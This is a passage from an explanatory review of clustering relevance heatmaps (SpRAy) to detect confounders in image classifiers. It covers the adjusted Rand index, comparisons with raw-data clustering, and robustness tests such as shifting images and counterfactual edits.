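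They therefore drew the clusters by hand on t-SNE plots and on plots from a similar method, UMAP. UMAP separated the groups more sharply but tended to break up the larger one, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many strategies to expect. The true labels confirmed that some of the groups were real, but an analyst normally has no such confirmation. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without prior knowledge of the confounder could have found the same groups. Their scores are probably closer to the best SpRAy can do on these datasets than to what a new user would get.

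They also noticed that heatmaps a person could easily read did not necessarily produce good clusters. On the faces, the heatmaps often made sense but the clusters did not, while on Squares, worse-looking heatmaps often produced excellent clusters. Clustering only needs heatmaps to be similar within a group and different between groups, and heatmaps that look like noise can meet both conditions if the noise is consistent.

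### The adjusted Rand index

Comparing one set of clusters with another, or with known labels, requires a measure that doesn't depend on what the clusters are called. One such measure is the Rand index, which is the share of all pairs of images on which the two groupings agree. They agree on a pair if the two images are together in both groupings or apart in both.

Of the four small images from earlier, two are light and two are dark, and each has a tag at position A or B. Clustering the photographs separates light from dark, and clustering the heatmaps separates A from B. No pair of images is together in both groupings. Two pairs are apart in both, light-A with dark-B and light-B with dark-A. The groupings therefore agree on two of the six pairs, which gives a Rand index of 2/6, or 0.33.

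That looks like some agreement, but two unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs by luck. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) warns that the plain index is close to 1 for almost any reasonable clustering, and *AICCA* (2022), an atlas of cloud types, notes that it tends to rise with the number of clusters. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\mathrm{RI} - E}{1 - E}$$

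Here $\mathrm{RI}$ is the plain index and $E$ is its average over random groupings, usually with the same cluster sizes. Identical groupings have an ARI of 1, and unrelated ones have an ARI of about 0. Four images can form two pairs in three ways. One way matches the light and dark grouping exactly and has an RI of 1, and the other two have an RI of 1/3, so $E$ is 5/9. The ARI is then (1/3 − 5/9) / (1 − 5/9) = −0.5, which means less agreement than chance. With ten copies of each image, the ARI is −0.03, which is close to 0 because whether an image is light or dark reveals essentially nothing about where its tag is.

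*The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) points out that $E$ depends on which random groupings one averages over. For example, fixing only the number of clusters gives a different baseline from fixing their sizes, so scores are comparable only if they use the same type of baseline.

The ARI describes the watermark result more fairly than accuracy does. SpRAy labeled 94.4% of the non-smiling faces correctly, but putting all 500 in one group would have been right for 98%. The ARI is 0.26 for SpRAy's groups and 0 for the single group.

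The ARI can be low even when clustering isolates a rare confounder. Suppose clustering separates the ten confounder images perfectly but cuts the other 490 images into two halves. An analyst would welcome this result, but the ARI is only 0.07, because the split breaks up tens of thousands of pairs and the ten images account for just 45. *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026) objects to the index because splitting a true class lowers the score almost as much as merging two.

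*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) recommends the ARI when the true groups are large and equal in size. For uneven groups, it recommends adjusted mutual information, which measures how much knowing one grouping reduces uncertainty about the other and, like the ARI, is corrected for chance. For a confounder present in ten images, it is clearest to also report how many of the ten are in the cluster and how many other images the cluster contains.

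### Raw data and heatmaps scored on the same labels

Delzer and Bender's results show how well relevance clusters match known labels, but not whether clusters of raw images would match them better or worse. A few other studies compared the two kinds of clustering, mostly to find hidden subclasses. These studies usually merge several known classes into one, train a classifier on the merged labels, and check whether clustering recovers the original classes.

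Kage and Andreadis (2021), in *Class Introspection*, used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They merged two digits into one class and trained a simple network, which reached about 98% accuracy. They then computed heatmaps with SHAP, a method that divides the score among the pixels according to each pixel's average contribution. They reduced each heatmap from 784 numbers to 5 and applied DBSCAN. If a class split into two large clusters, it might contain a hidden subclass.

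As a baseline, Kage and Andreadis applied the same reduction and clustering to the digits themselves. Clustering the raw digits revealed the merger of 0 and 1 but not that of 1 and 8, even after they tried a range of neighbourhood distances. Clustering the heatmaps revealed both. They ran all 45 pairs, but they show histograms for individual cases and give no overall score, so it is unclear how often the heatmaps had the advantage. Their histogram for the heatmaps covers 0 and 1, a pair that clustering the raw digits had also separated.

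The paper reports that DBSCAN puts the whole class in one cluster or treats most of it as noise if the neighbourhood distance is badly chosen. It describes its reduction to five numbers as "extremely fragile" to scaling and rotation, and the method as unsuitable for complex photographs. The method suits digits because they are centred and upright. It also needs a classifier that has learned the difference between the subclasses. A network that recognises the other eight digits and assigns everything else to the merged class may have no separate strategies to find.

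In an earlier study, *Clusters in Explanation Space*, Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019) scored clusters from both kinds of data. They wanted to find subtypes of disease. They divided each dataset's classes into two sets and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell the sets apart. They then clustered the original data and the SHAP explanations with the same algorithm. The table gives the adjusted mutual information between the clusters and the original classes.

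| Data | Original data | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothes | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Brain measurements, by age group | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Gene activity in tumours, by subtype | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The explanations scored higher than the raw data in every row. Fashion-MNIST is the only image dataset here, since the brain data were 164 summary measurements per person. The score of zero for the raw pictures is surprisingly low, because trousers and pullovers cover quite different pixels, and it suggests that a better baseline was possible. When Schulz and colleagues first reduced both kinds of data to two dimensions with t-SNE, the Fashion-MNIST scores rose to 0.13 for the raw pictures and 0.71 for the explanations, still a wide gap. The clothes are centred and upright, so these results don't show what happens when a feature can appear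 anywhere in the image.

Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations*, also tested the two inputs combined. They used time series, such as recordings of hand movements, instead of images. They merged the original classes into two, trained a network, and clustered the signals and heatmaps separately and together. The table gives the ARI for each.

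| Data and merged class | Signals | Heatmaps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures, first | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Hand gestures, second | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Insect wingbeats, first | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Insect wingbeats, second | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Simulated signals, first | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Simulated signals, second | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Heatmaps alone beat signals alone in four of the six cases, and the combination was best in five and practically tied in the other. These scores support clustering both together, and Mikołajczyk and colleagues' study of skin lesions had no such scores. Part of the gain came from the number of clusters, which a rule of thumb set separately each time. For the second class of gestures, the rule gave three clusters for the signals and four, the correct number, for the combination.

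Bohne and colleagues made two design choices that probably helped. They rescaled signals and heatmaps so that each would contribute equally, and they used dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis to line up two series before comparing them. Unlike ordinary pixel distances, this method can match a pattern even if it occurs slightly later in one recording.

All three studies looked for hidden classes. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) tested SpRAy on a confounder, scoring it on photographs of cartons with labels for the Chinese watermark that Anders and colleagues had found. In two of SpRAy's four clusters, the three images nearest the centre all had the watermark. The paper compared SpRAy with its own method, which separates relevance inside the network, but not with clustering the photographs. There seems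 to be no published study that scores clusters of photographs and clusters of heatmaps against the same labelled confounder, although one may well exist.

### Comparing with raw images and a randomised network

Most analysts have no labels for the confounder, but they can still test whether a cluster depends on the classifier, on position or on arbitrary settings.

Clustering the raw images with the same algorithm, number of clusters and neighbourhood size takes little extra work and gives a baseline for the heatmap clusters. Mikołajczyk and colleagues compared the two by eye, but the ARI would measure how closely they agree. If it is close to 0, similarity between the photographs doesn't explain the heatmap clusters, though they could still reflect noise. A high ARI may mean that image content has leaked into the heatmaps. Even without such leakage, a classifier that relies on the background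 should produce heatmap clusters that match the background. For relevance inside the network, the activations of the same layer are a better comparison than the pixels, since they show whether the groups already exist before relevance is calculated.

Clustering the heatmaps of a randomised network helps tell the two explanations apart. If the resulting clusters have a high ARI with the original groups, those groups don't depend on anything the network learned. The test needs several sets of random weights, because a single set could match or miss the groups by chance.

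If the groups disappear, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because random weights may just produce noise. A more demanding comparison uses a network trained on the same task with data in which the confounder is no longer correlated with the class. Delzer and Bender had trained such networks, but to stand in for a human expert. If clustering those networks' heatmaps of the same faces had also produced groups by background colour, the biased network's reliance on background could not have been the reason for the groups.

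### Moving the images and changing the grid

Shifting the images shows whether a cluster depends on position, but only if each image moves by a different amount. If $T$ is a shift that wraps around at the edges and both heatmaps move with their images, then

$$\|Tr - Ts\|^2 = \|r - s\|^2$$

because both heatmaps contain the same values in the same new places. Moving the whole collection by 20 pixels would therefore leave every cluster unchanged, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that position doesn't matter. Rotating every image by 90 degrees has the same flaw.

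A better version adds one randomly shifted copy of each image, clusters originals and copies together, and counts how often a copy lands in the same cluster as its original. Some matches will occur by chance. If three clusters contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the images, a copy assigned at random in those proportions has a 46% chance of matching its original (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A result near that level means the clusters reflect the position of the evidence rather than its content. The analyst should also check that the predictions stay the same, because a shift can cut off part of the subject, and whatever fills the empty strip can act as a new feature, as the padding did in the aeroplane photographs.

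Rotated copies work in the same way and suit images with no natural "up", such as skin lesions and tissue slides. *Less is More* (2024) notes that clustering attribution maps by appearance can't group examples of the same feature in different orientations. It instead groups pairs of images and heatmaps by meaning. A cluster should fail the test if it reflects a confounder defined by its fixed position in the frame, because moving the image changes that position.

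Changing the grid size, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did in 2019, tests whether the groups depend on an arbitrary setting. The ARI between the clusters from two grids would measure how much they differ. If two clusters merge on a coarser grid and their images show the same feature, position had probably split one strategy. If a cluster appears on only one grid, the boundaries between cells may have created it. A cluster that appears on every grid can still mix two features that share a location, so somebody also has to look at the images. For relevance inside the network, the equivalent test is to try several layers, but Delzer and Bender's results show that a real group can be clear in one layer and fragmented in another, so disappearing in one layer is not enough to dismiss a group.

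### Editing the suspected feature

None of these comparisons shows that a feature influences the decision. Showing that requires changing the feature and checking whether the prediction changes, as in the tests with the copyright tag, the padding and the black frames. The edit should change nothing else, and an equally large edit to something irrelevant should serve as a control.

If the cluster represents a strategy, removing the feature should change the scores of images in the cluster more than those of images outside it that also contain the feature. If the scores change equally in both groups, the classifier uses the feature, but the cluster doesn't identify the images for which it does so. If no scores change, the cluster may reflect something the network detects but doesn't use, like the black bar in the two-channel example.

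Software can also look for the edit. Delzer and Bender used a counterfactual explainer, a program that changes an image slightly but plausibly until the prediction flips. In one case, it flipped the prediction from not smiling to smiling by making the watermark bolder, and left the mouth as it was. This is direct evidence that the network relied on the watermark for that image, in the task where SpRAy's label accuracy fell to 20%. But the explainer works on one image at a time, so someone still has to find out how common the strategy is.

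Retraining on altered images tests whether a feature is needed for accuracy, not whether the original network used it. Tinauer and colleagues trained networks on black-and-white brain scans, which had lost most of their texture. When the skull was also removed from the scans, these networks were almost as accurate as those trained on greyscale scans, so texture is hardly necessary for this level of accuracy. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that their networks relied mainly on the shape and volume of the brain. But the networks trained on greyscale scans may still have used texture, since a new network can learn to do without a feature that an old one used. Giving the black-and-white scans to the original network would test it directly, although its predictions might also change simply because it had never seen such images.
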